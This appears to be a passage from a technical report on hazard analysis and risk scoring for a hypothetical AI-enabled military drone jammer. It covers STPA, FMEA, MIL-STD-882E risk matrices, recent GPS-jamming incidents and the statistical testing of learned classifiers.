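| Transmit switch | Sticks in the "on" position | Jamming continues after an order to stop |

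The method is good at catching ordinary hardware faults that nobody would think to choose as a top event. It is weaker on combinations of failures, because engineers normally consider one at a time, and weaker still on software. Engineers could add a row for the classifier with the failure "mislabels a signal", but a classifier that mislabels one signal in a thousand has not broken down if that was its error rate when it passed its tests.

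A system can also cause harm when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy test in which a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as planned, and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. An engineer checking each part for faults would have found none. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, which may operate as their developers trained them to and still create hazards.

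### STPA in four steps

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA for such cases. It is based on the idea that safety depends on control, and that accidents happen when no person or mechanism keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

In **step 1, losses and hazards**, the analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the example jammer, these could be death or injury, a successful drone attack on the base, and an unintended conflict with the neighbour. The conflict counts because in STPA a loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable.

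The analysts then name the hazards, which in STPA must be conditions that the system's designers or operators can control. A jamming signal above a set strength on the approach path is a hazard, but an aircraft on approach is not, because they cannot control it. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the signal on the approach path must stay below that strength.

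**Step 2 is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what. The base commander sets rules for the operator, the operator arms and stops the software, and the software turns the transmitter on and off. Information travels back up, for instance through the operator's display. The airport's air traffic controllers belong in the diagram too, since they may be the first to learn that something is wrong.

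**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the software's command to transmit, they are:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software doesn't jam a drone that is approaching the base |
| Present when dangerous | The software jams the airport's navigation frequency while an aircraft is on approach |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software starts jamming before a friendly patrol has moved to its backup frequency |
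| Too long or too short | The software keeps jamming after the drone has gone |

Transmitting is unsafe only in some situations, so each example names one. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations and could miss some.

In the fourth and final step, the analysts develop loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the jammer may keep transmitting after the drone has gone because its own transmission drowns out its receiver. The software then cannot detect that the drone's link has fallen silent, and it goes on treating the drone as present. No component has failed, and the remedy is a design change, such as regular pauses to listen. Analysts also ask why a correct command might not take effect, and one possible cause is the stuck switch from the FMEA.

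### A late stop in New Mexico

An accident in 2026 shows why the analysis should extend beyond the jammer. On the night of 14 May, an air ambulance crashed in the mountains near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people aboard, while the US military was jamming satellite navigation in the area. The jamming was scheduled, and a notice had warned pilots of it.

*Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the sequence of events. Shortly after midnight, the pilot reported losing GPS. At 00:01:17 the air traffic controller phoned a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. Pilots and controllers call this request "stop buzzer", according to AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*. The supervisor contacted the military at about 00:05. The aircraft's tracking data returned to normal at 00:07:34, more than six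 minutes after the controller's call.

The crew then said they could see Ruidoso and would land visually. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming, and the tracking data degraded again within a minute. The aircraft hit the mountainside at about 00:15, on a moonless night.

The cause of the crash is still unknown. The U.S. Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) describes the jamming as a possible contributor to the crew's loss of navigation. John Cox, a retired airline pilot quoted in WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026), thinks something else must have contributed, because losing GPS should not bring down an aircraft.

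Whatever the investigators conclude, an STPA analyst would have wanted to examine two control actions in this sequence beforehand: the stop order, which took minutes to pass along a chain of people, and the permission to resume jamming while the aircraft still had mountains to cross. An FMEA of the jammers would include neither, because the jammers did what their operators wanted.

A safeguard against one hazard can create another. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) reports that some tests at the nearby White Sands range use false GPS signals. The Army placed powerful jammers around the edge of the range to keep these signals from misleading civil aircraft.

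### The example jammer's hazard list

The analysis of the supervised version identifies five main hazards. An analyst can record an already known hazard using any of the three methods, so the table shows which methods would lead an analyst to find each one.

| Hazard | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of a protected signal | Finds it, as an obvious top event | Finds a broken lock-out, misses an outdated file | Finds it |
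| Loss of friendly communications | Finds it only if someone makes it a top event | Misses it when all the equipment works | Finds it, as a fault of timing |
| Interference with a rival's warning radar | Usually misses it | Misses it, except through excess power | Finds it if conflict is among the losses |
| Transmission after an order to stop | Finds it | Finds a stuck switch or broken link, misses a slow chain of people | Finds it |
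| Response to deceptive signals | Handles it badly | Misses it | Finds it |

The jammed warning radar is the easiest hazard to leave out. All the equipment on both sides may be working, and the harm depends on how the rival interprets the jamming, which is not an engineering matter. Even analysts who use STPA are likely to miss this hazard if they list only injury and damage as losses in step 1.

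An opponent can send deceptive signals that imitate a drone's control link to make the jammer transmit, perhaps on a frequency that the base needs. This could happen even if the receiver and classifier were both working correctly. A fault tree can include the deception as an event, but the opponent chooses when it happens, so it has no failure rate and any probability would be a guess. In step 4 of STPA, analysts build scenarios and ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw.

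The base's own signals can have a similar effect on other people's equipment. In March 2025, airliners near Washington's Reagan National Airport received false collision warnings. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that the warnings included ten instructions to pilots to manoeuvre, and that three aircraft broke off their landings. By their account, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the warnings to a Secret Service counter-drone system operating outside the frequency limits agreed with the FAA. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. If the FAA was right, an analyst who assumed that operators would keep to the agreed limits would have missed this hazard.

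### What STPA has found in learning systems

The closest published analysis to the supervised jammer is *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022). It examines a planned US Air Force flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A separate safety filter would override the network if the wingman risked a collision or was about to leave the test area. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied STPA to the whole system, including the ground station and the filter. They identified unsafe actions and scenarios and derived safety requirements before anyone built the system. They assumed daylight, clear weather, almost no other traffic and a safety pilot on board who could take over, but a jammer at a tense border has little of that protection.

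Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, went further and ran experiments, with US Army funding. They trained a neural network to fly a simulated delivery drone using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Because nobody can read individual commands out of the network, they split the mission into phases and tested each under worsening conditions. In 20 flights past a single tree at each wind speed, the drone succeeded every time in still air, 95% of the time at 4.5 m/s, and 55% of the time at 9 m/s. The main fault was steering too weakly or too strongly.

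Even in still air, the drone completed every flight but broke the rule on minimum distance from obstacles, so an assessor who looked only at the success rate would have missed the violation. The team concluded that the drone was safe only in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. Twenty flights per condition is a small sample, and the team did not report whether retraining fixed the problem.

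STPA also seems to fit existing military procedures. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a US defence briefing, recommends STPA to help evaluate AI and maps its four steps onto the military's standard system safety process. According to *A Structured and Comprehensive Air Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2022), the helicopter maker Bell combined STPA with MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, for a US Army reconnaissance aircraft, partly to cover human factors and cybersecurity in the same analysis.

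The method also doesn't have to take much staff time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study of service reliability at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Probabilities and the analyst's judgment

STPA deliberately produces no probabilities, which is the usual complaint about it. It is a worst-case method, in which analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists to catch it. But the Pentagon's risk scores combine severity with probability, and a long list is hard to act on if it doesn't separate weekly events from once-a-century ones.

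US Army presenters at the STAMP Workshop (2021) proposed replacing probability in the risk matrix with the effectiveness of the measures against each hazard. One reason to do this, according to the thesis *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), is that people using the matrix tend to overlook hazards they cannot quantify. The proposal only partly solves the problem, because a good safeguard against a daily hazard may let through more harm than a poor safeguard against one that almost never happens.

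NASA's experience is a warning against relying on qualitative methods alone. After an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, the agency turned away from such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). It came to value fault trees and probability calculations only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

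Yet precise numbers can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

For the example jammer, it makes sense to calculate probabilities where data exist. Engineers can test hundreds of switches to learn how often one sticks, and they can measure the classifier's error rate, but only for signals like those in the test. They have no such data on whether an opponent will decide to send deceptive signals, so it would be more honest to leave that probability blank.

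The other complaint is that the results of STPA depend on who carries it out. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, largely concedes this. He proposes a more formal procedure for the last step because new practitioners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. He and Leveson are more confident in their handbook, where they claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they both teach the method and cite workshops devoted to it as evidence, and a longer list of scenarios is not necessarily more useful.

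Fault trees and FMEA also depend on who does the analysis, as the shared frequency file showed. Engineers alone would probably not know which frequencies the patrols use or what the neighbour's radars are for, so the group should also include a spectrum manager, an operator, someone from the airport and someone who studies the neighbour's forces.

### What field learning does to the list

The supervised jammer's model is fixed, so its hazard list stays valid until someone changes the equipment, the software or the surroundings. The field-learning version's model changes as it learns, so its list can go out of date even if no one changes any of these.

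Suppose learning raises the classifier's chance of mistaking the airport's signal for a drone link from 0.01 to 0.05 a day. The top event in the fault tree then becomes more than four times as likely, happening about once in 53 years, but the printed tree still gives once in 230 years. The operator's figure may also change, because people who have learned to spot one model's mistakes may not spot the next one's. In the FMEA, the rows for switches and amplifiers still hold, but any row for the classifier describes it as it was before the learning.

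The STPA results stay valid for longer. "Jams the airport's frequency while an aircraft is on approach" is unsafe whatever the model has learned, but the scenarios that explain how it could happen go out of date as the model learns. Analysts also need to add learning itself to the control diagram, because the field-learning jammer's data collection and training happen at the base every day. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that earlier adaptations of STPA left out data collection and model training, and they extended the diagram to cover both.

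"Update the model" is therefore a command to analyse like any other. The software might fail to update after the airport changes its equipment. It might update from signals an opponent sent to mislead it, or in the middle of an attack, before anyone can check the result. It might also keep learning through a quiet month until it can no longer recognise a rare but dangerous drone.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) concerns the most advanced general-purpose AI. It treats a mismatch between a model and its safeguards as a hazard. If the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. The example jammer could meet such a rule by checking every updated model against recordings of all the protected signals, and returning to the last tested model if the new one labels any of those signals as a target.

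That check covers only signals that somebody has recorded. Detecting unfamiliar ones is harder, and developers don't always have a way to do it. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), three specialists answered safety questions about their own learning systems, and one had no complete answer on how the system would notice conditions outside its training. For the field-learning jammer, each entry on the hazard list should therefore include the assumption it rests on, such as the classifier's error rate on aviation signals, and the measured value at which engineers must reopen the entry.

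## Scoring the risk and deciding who may accept it

A list of hazards does not show which ones to fix first, or who may accept the risk from the rest. American programmes settle both questions with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a standards catalogue entry, lists an amended version of September 2023 as the one in force, so a programme office should check its tables against that version. A full replacement is overdue. DeLuca (2024) reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force was to prepare an edition F if the reviewers recommended it. A search in December 2026 found no sign that edition F had been published.

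### Severity, probability and the matrix

The standard calls an unintended harmful event a mishap. In the 2012 text, an assessor first puts each possible mishap into one of four severity categories. Any one of the results listed for a category is enough to place a mishap there, and those results include environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
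| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury costing at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury costing no working day | Under $100,000 |

The assessor then chooses a probability level and reads the risk off a matrix:

| Probability in the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
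|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings are never enough to place a hazard at this level. Under the standard, measured frequencies are preferable to verbal descriptions wherever suitable data exist, and Improbable generally means less than one in a million.

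### Who accepts what

Before a programme exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the remaining risk. The 2012 text leaves the choice of official to a separate Pentagon instruction, DoDI 5000.02. Under the Pentagon's long-standing rule, the acquisition chief of the military service accepts High risks, a programme executive officer (who oversees a group of programmes) accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. For High and Serious risks, a user representative at the same level as the accepting official must also agree.

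The score therefore determines how senior the person who accepts the risk must be. This gives a programme manager who is short of time a reason to rate a risk "Medium" rather than higher.

If accident reports or experience with similar systems show that a risk is higher than officials believed when they accepted it, somebody must accept it again at the revised level.

No one in this chain represents airline passengers. A new agreement partly fills that gap inside the United States. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that five departments signed it in November 2026. Under the agreement, the FAA assesses the safety risk of proposed counter-drone systems. If it thinks the precautions are too weak, it can take its own protective measures, such as closing airspace. The departments have not published the text, and their summary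 does not make clear whether the FAA could stop a jammer from being fielded or only keep aircraft away from it.

### Scoring the example jammer

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the supervised jammer's classifications leads it to jam a protected signal. It classifies 200 signals a day, so

200 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 7.3 events a year.

The error rate is an assumption, and whether tests could support it is a separate question. The rate covers every protected signal, and on the fault tree's figures, about half of the events it counts would involve the airport's navigation signal. It doesn't include any reduction from the lock-out filter because, under the standard, programmes record the initial risk before counting any safeguards.

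Over a service life of ten years, also an illustrative figure, the jammer would jam a protected signal 73 times. That is Frequent by any reading. The score then depends on what the assessor thinks each event does:

| Assumed result of each event | Severity | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot has to repeat a radio call | Negligible | Medium | Programme manager |
| Airlines lose $200,000 in diverted flights | Marginal | Serious | Programme executive officer |
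| Three people go to hospital | Critical | High | Service acquisition chief |
| Somebody dies | Catastrophic | High | Service acquisition chief |

The jammer is the same in every row. The bottom row is also absurd, because it implies 73 fatal accidents. The mistake is to pair the frequency of the *jamming* with the severity of the worst *accident*, when the standard requires the probability of that accident.

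The assessor therefore also needs to know what share of jamming events end in a death. If it were one in 1,000, the expected number of fatal accidents from the 73 events in ten years would be 0.073. That is "unlikely, but possible", or Remote, so the risk is Serious. The assessor should also score the same 73 events as a nuisance, and that risk is Medium if each one only makes a pilot repeat a call. A programme should score several outcomes in this way and send the hazard to the official responsible for the highest resulting risk level.

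The answer changes again if the Pentagon buys a hundred of these jammers for similar sites, because the expected number of fatal accidents rises to 7.3. The standard classes a mishap that "will occur several times" across a fleet as Occasional. A catastrophic mishap at that level is a High risk, which an official would miss by scoring one jammer at a time.

### What interference has done to aircraft

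Reports of interference with satellite navigation are now routine. *GNSS Interference*, by the pilot-training company FlightSafety, cites an FAA average of 900 reports a day worldwide in June 2025 of spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). The difference between these figures can't be read as an increase, because one covers only spoofing and the agencies may count differently. Ships are also affected, and *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026) reports that the Middle East crisis of early 2026 brought the densest maritime jamming on record.

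Loss of GPS rarely ends in a crash, because crews fall back on other instruments. But two recent losses were followed by fatal crashes, which are the best available evidence of how bad the outcome can be.

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, an Embraer 190, lost both its GPS systems while approaching Grozny in southern Russia. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024* puts the loss at 04:25 UTC. The crew asked controllers for headings, tried twice to land in poor visibility, and then turned back for Baku, according to FlightGlobal's report on the preliminary findings of the Kazakh-led investigation. At 05:13:31, about 48 minutes after the GPS failed, the flight data indicate a loud bang. The aircraft lost its primary controls one second later and all hydraulic pressure within three seconds, according to The Astana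 Times' *Preliminary Report on AZAL Crash Reveals Sonic Boom, Mid-Air Failures*. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

The investigators presume that warhead fragments caused the damage but could not establish where the warhead came from (OC Media, *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*). The inquiry was still open in May 2026 (Report, *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau*, 2026).

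The interference made the approach harder but did not bring this aircraft down, and the aircraft still worked after 48 minutes without GPS. That effect alone would score as Marginal or lower. But the loss of signal may have kept the flight near Grozny for longer while, by President Putin's account, air defences there were repelling a drone raid. (Poor visibility might have prevented a landing anyway.) An assessor should therefore not count the 38 deaths as the result of jamming, but should note that armies tend to jam and fire missiles at the same times and in the same places, such as at a base under drone attack.

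The cause of the New Mexico air ambulance crash of May 2026 is still unknown. Three other aircraft lost GPS in the area that night, according to the NTSB, and one crew had trouble identifying a ground-based beacon and needed extra help. The official notice had warned that GPS might be unavailable up to 240 nautical miles (about 440 km) away at 10,000 feet. Steve Arroyo, a former airline pilot quoted in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said losing GPS matters near mountains because GPS keeps an aircraft within narrow margins on approach, and a crew using older methods may drift outside them.

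These cases justify Catastrophic as the worst credible severity. They also suggest that one death per 1,000 events is too pessimistic as a world average. At 900 reports a day there would be about 330,000 a year, so the true share is probably below one in 100,000. It could be much higher for a jammer near an airport, because an aircraft on approach has little height or time to spare. The score doesn't depend on settling this. At one in 100,000, the expected number of fatal accidents in ten years is 0.00073, still well above one in a million, so the level remains Remote and the risk Serious.

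### How much control the software has

Under the standard, these two factors are not enough on their own when software is involved. Engineers can estimate a switch's failure rate from experience with other switches, but most software is written for one application and has no such history. The Department of Defense therefore adds a separate matrix, which combines severity with the degree of control the software has. The matrix gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, and software rated 1 requires the most work.

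| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no planned safe way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a separate controller must complete each command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
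| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum analysis and testing, and is not a risk score. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 4 they only have to run safety tests.

In the software categories, "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" describe whether anything can stop a fault in time. Directive 3000.09 uses the same words for who selects the target. The supervised jammer is autonomous under the directive, but that alone does not put it in software category 1.

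The jammer can act 50 times in the 5 seconds its operator needs to stop it, so the operator cannot prevent harm done by the first few transmissions, such as alarming a neighbour's radar crew. The lock-out filter might, since it can act before the transmission starts. It would move the jammer into category 2 if it were independent of the classifier, but the jammer belongs in category 1 if both rely on the same file of protected frequencies. The filter also does not protect signals missing from the protected list, and the neighbour's radar may well be one of them.

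Category 1 is the safer reading, because its definition refers to preventing "a mishap or hazard" and the hazard exists as soon as the jamming begins. One can argue for category 2 where the harm builds up slowly. An aircraft that loses its navigation signal for 5 seconds will probably be fine, so an operator who notices at once may prevent the accident.

The choice between the two categories affects the index only when the worst outcome is Critical. If a jammed approach could kill someone, the worst outcome is Catastrophic, and both categories give index 1. The operator-approved version can reach category 3, and so index 2, but only if the operator has some source of information besides the classifier's label, because merely confirming what the screen shows adds very little.

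Index 1 work is difficult to do for a neural network. Engineers can read the network's code, but its behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data, and reading those numbers reveals little about which signals it will confuse. If a programme leaves index 1 work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks for formal acceptance of a High risk. With a learned classifier, an honest manager may end up asking for acceptance, which would raise the example jammer from the Serious rating based on its probabilities to High.

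### The mathematical case against the matrix

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards and can rate the smaller of two risks as the larger.

The standard's own matrix does this. An appendix gives example figures for the probability levels: at least 1 in 10 for Frequent, 1 in 100 for Probable, 1 in 1,000 for Occasional and one in a million for Remote. Take two hazards that are both Marginal:

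- A loss of $100,000 with a probability of 0.01 is Probable, and therefore Serious. The expected loss is $1,000.
- A loss of $900,000 with a probability of 0.009 is Occasional, and therefore Medium. The expected loss is $8,100.

The hazard with eight times the average loss gets the lower score, so a more junior official may accept it. Fear of disaster is generally a reasonable ground for scoring rare disasters highly, as defenders of matrices sometimes argue, but it doesn't justify the scores here, because the larger loss has the lower score.

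The probability categories are also too wide. Remote covers a thousandfold range, so a safeguard could make an accident 500 times rarer without changing the score. The example figures also do not match the verbal descriptions well. The jammer's rate of 0.073 fatal accidents in ten years fits the description "unlikely, but possible", which makes the risk Serious, but it falls in the numerical range for Probable, which makes the risk High.

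A programme can also lower its scores by dividing a hazard into pieces. A fatal accident with a probability of 0.004 is rated Occasional in probability and High in risk. If the programme splits it into five equally likely hazards, one for each kind of protected signal, each has a probability of 0.0008. Each is then rated Remote and only Serious, even though the people under the flight path face the same total risk.

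Cox's most serious finding is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. The harms a jammer causes fit that pattern fairly well.

In reply, supporters say that a matrix is meant for sorting decisions among officials, not for calculating how to spend a safety budget. They add that it gives engineers, lawyers and commanders a small shared vocabulary for their arguments, and that where data are poor, a precise expected loss would only look more scientific. These points have some merit, particularly the last, since nobody knows within a factor of a hundred how often jamming near an airport would kill. But they only justify using the matrix to choose the official, who still needs other information to make the decision. The standard already requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability. Programmes could also attach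 the estimated range of probability, the expected harm and the total for all related hazards.

### Tiers and thresholds for military AI

Schemes designed for military AI tend to classify a system by type before anyone calculates a probability. R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general, has proposed a qualitative model for evaluating such systems, and the international law blog Opinio Juris has published a hierarchy with five tiers of risk. Tiers let reviewers match their scrutiny to the system, so that software for ordering spare parts does not have to go through the checks that an autonomous weapon needs. They can also be applied to a design before there are test results.

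A tier is a poor guide to the risk at a particular site, though. If the supervised jammer's tier depends only on its function and autonomy, it gets the same safeguards in an empty desert as it does 20 km from a nuclear-armed rival. Jamming is also easy to put in too low a tier, because it is non-lethal and its direct effects are reversible. Reviewers could sensibly use tiers to decide how deep a review should go, then use MIL-STD-882E to score the hazards of each deployment.

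A threshold sets a level of risk above which nobody may use the weapon, whereas the matrix allows even a High risk if a senior enough official accepts it. Philosophers and lawyers who debate autonomous weapons disagree about whether the threshold should be absolute or depend on how well people would do the same task. Suppose human operators would wrongly jam a protected signal 15 times a year. The jammer, at 7.3 times a year, would pass a test that compares it with them, but both would fail an absolute limit of one a year. The comparison with operators is less fair than it seems, because they would probably transmit less often, and because it leaves out a third choice, not jamming near an airport at all, which would cause no such events.

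### Scoring a war started by mistake

None of these schemes deals well with the worst outcome the example jammer could cause, which is a war that starts when the neighbour mistakes the jamming for the start of an attack and fires. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* harm. The people who fire intend the deaths they cause, so a strict reader could leave the war out of the assessment.

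Including the risk of war in the assessment doesn't help much, because the highest severity category begins at one death or $10 million and so covers both a single fatal accident and a nuclear war. Suppose the jammer had one chance in two million of starting a war that killed 10 million people, which gives an expected 5 deaths. Because the probability is below one in a million, it is classed as Improbable. The risk is therefore rated Medium, and the programme manager may accept it. A hazard likely to kill one person at some time in the jammer's life is rated High, and the decision to accept it goes to the service's acquisition chief.

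The probability is a guess anyway, because no record exists of how often misdirected jamming signals lead to war, and experience at the base would accumulate far too slowly to estimate it. Even if all 73 events in ten years passed without a war, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance per event was below about 4%. Escalation models can help identify what might make a war more likely, but they cannot supply a frequency for the matrix.

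Scoring the risk of war is better than leaving it unscored, because busy officials read the scores and may overlook hazards that have none. The standard allows a programme to adapt its matrix with formal approval. A programme could add a severity category above Catastrophic for armed conflict with another state and rule that any risk in that category is at least High, however low its estimated probability. Even then, the service's acquisition chief, whose expertise is in buying equipment, would decide whether to accept the risk. That decision belongs with someone responsible for policy towards the neighbour, but the standard does not require anyone to ask such a person.

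### When delay counts as a risk

The matrix measures the harm a system might do but not the harm it might prevent. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum meant to correct this for counter-drone systems. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, ExecutiveGov reports. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. If officials don't answer a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. A corrected version in November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

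The memorandum also tells officials to reuse each other's work. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates new risk. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safeguards (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues.

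There is a good argument for this. A base without a jammer is exposed to drones every day that its request awaits approval, and a safety office that is responsible only for accidents will tend to ignore that exposure. Repeating the same review in three services also takes time that safety engineers could spend examining something new. The memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise any compromise of public safety, according to the department's release as carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

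The first objection is that the incentives favour approval. An official who says no must send a signed explanation to an organisation whose purpose is to get counter-drone systems into use. Officials who say yes must still document the risks they accept, but they don't face the same attention. Senator Ruben Gallego had raised a similar worry in June about the revision of Directive 3000.09. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and asked the Pentagon how it would offset any faster fielding (Gallego, 2026).

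Recent events lend some support to the worry. *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Lisa Dyer, who heads the industry group, said a US aviation safety database contains cases in which the government tested jamming without the usual notice to pilots. In February 2026, border officers near El Paso fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at what they thought were cartel drones. The targets were party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Defending the Homeland*, and the FAA closed the airspace around the city's airport the next day. Hegseth has cited the use of lasers on the southern border as proof that such defences can be deployed quickly and safely alongside civil aviation.

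The delay caused by a review is also temporary, while its benefits can last for years. Suppose a 30-day review of the example jammer discovers that the lock-out filter has been left switched off. The base is exposed to drones for a month, but if the filter, once switched on, fails only once in 100 attempts, the jammer disrupts protected signals about 0.7 times in ten years instead of 73. A review that finds nothing leaves the base exposed for just as long and only increases confidence in the jammer. Since nobody knows beforehand what a review will find, officials should at least score the drone threat in the same categories as the jammer's hazards. If a form lists "risk of inaction" without a severity or probability, officials can treat it as outweighing any hazard.

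Reusing an earlier review is the harder part to get right, because much of a jammer's risk comes from its surroundings. A review done in a desert covers the transmitter and the software, but not an airport 40 km from the new site or a border 20 km from it. Whether the rule against repetition applies would depend on whether "use case" includes the site, and officials should read the term to include it.

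The version that learns in the field raises the same problem even when it stays in one place. MIL-STD-882E counts computer data as part of the software, so a model that updates itself overnight is a different configuration from the one the engineers reviewed. But the memorandum permits a new review only after a *material* change that creates new risk, and nobody can tell whether an update is material without testing it.

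## Testing the system and arguing that it is safe

The risk scores for the example jammer depend on the assumption that one in 10,000 of its classifications leads it to jam a protected signal. Only testing can replace that assumption with evidence. A long test without errors can show that the error rate is probably below some limit, but no test can show that it is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

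(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

At any higher failure rate, a run without failures would have been even less likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and with n = 73 it gives the earlier limit of 4% on the chance that a jamming event starts a war.

Showing that the example jammer's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, or 150 days at 200 signals a day. If the jammer makes one error, showing the same limit takes about 47,000 trials, or 237 days. Even a jammer with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would fail this test about a quarter of the time by making at least one error in 30,000 trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 would take 41 years.

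These figures are also averages over all signals. If only two of the 200 signals a day come from the airport, the jammer classifies 300 airport signals in 150 days. Even if it made no errors on those, we could conclude only that it misclassifies fewer than 1 in 100 airport signals.

### Repeated signals and adapting opponents

Signals at a real base are not independent, because a drone's control link sends nearly the same signal thousands of times, and a classifier that labels it correctly once will probably do so every time. If the 30,000 signals came from only 300 transmitters, and the classifier treated all the signals from each transmitter alike, the test would amount to 300 trials, and the limit would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

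Published results can have the same weakness. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded radar-like pulses from 12 radios of the same model and trained neural networks to identify which radio had sent each pulse. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best network scored above 0.98 when the signal was strong. When signal and noise were equally strong, it did little better than guessing. But the training and test pulses came from the same four-second recordings, so the network may have learned quirks of the receiver or the session. To let researchers check for this, the team recorded the radios again the next day, and once more after heating them on a hot plate, but it has not yet reported how the networks perform on those recordings.

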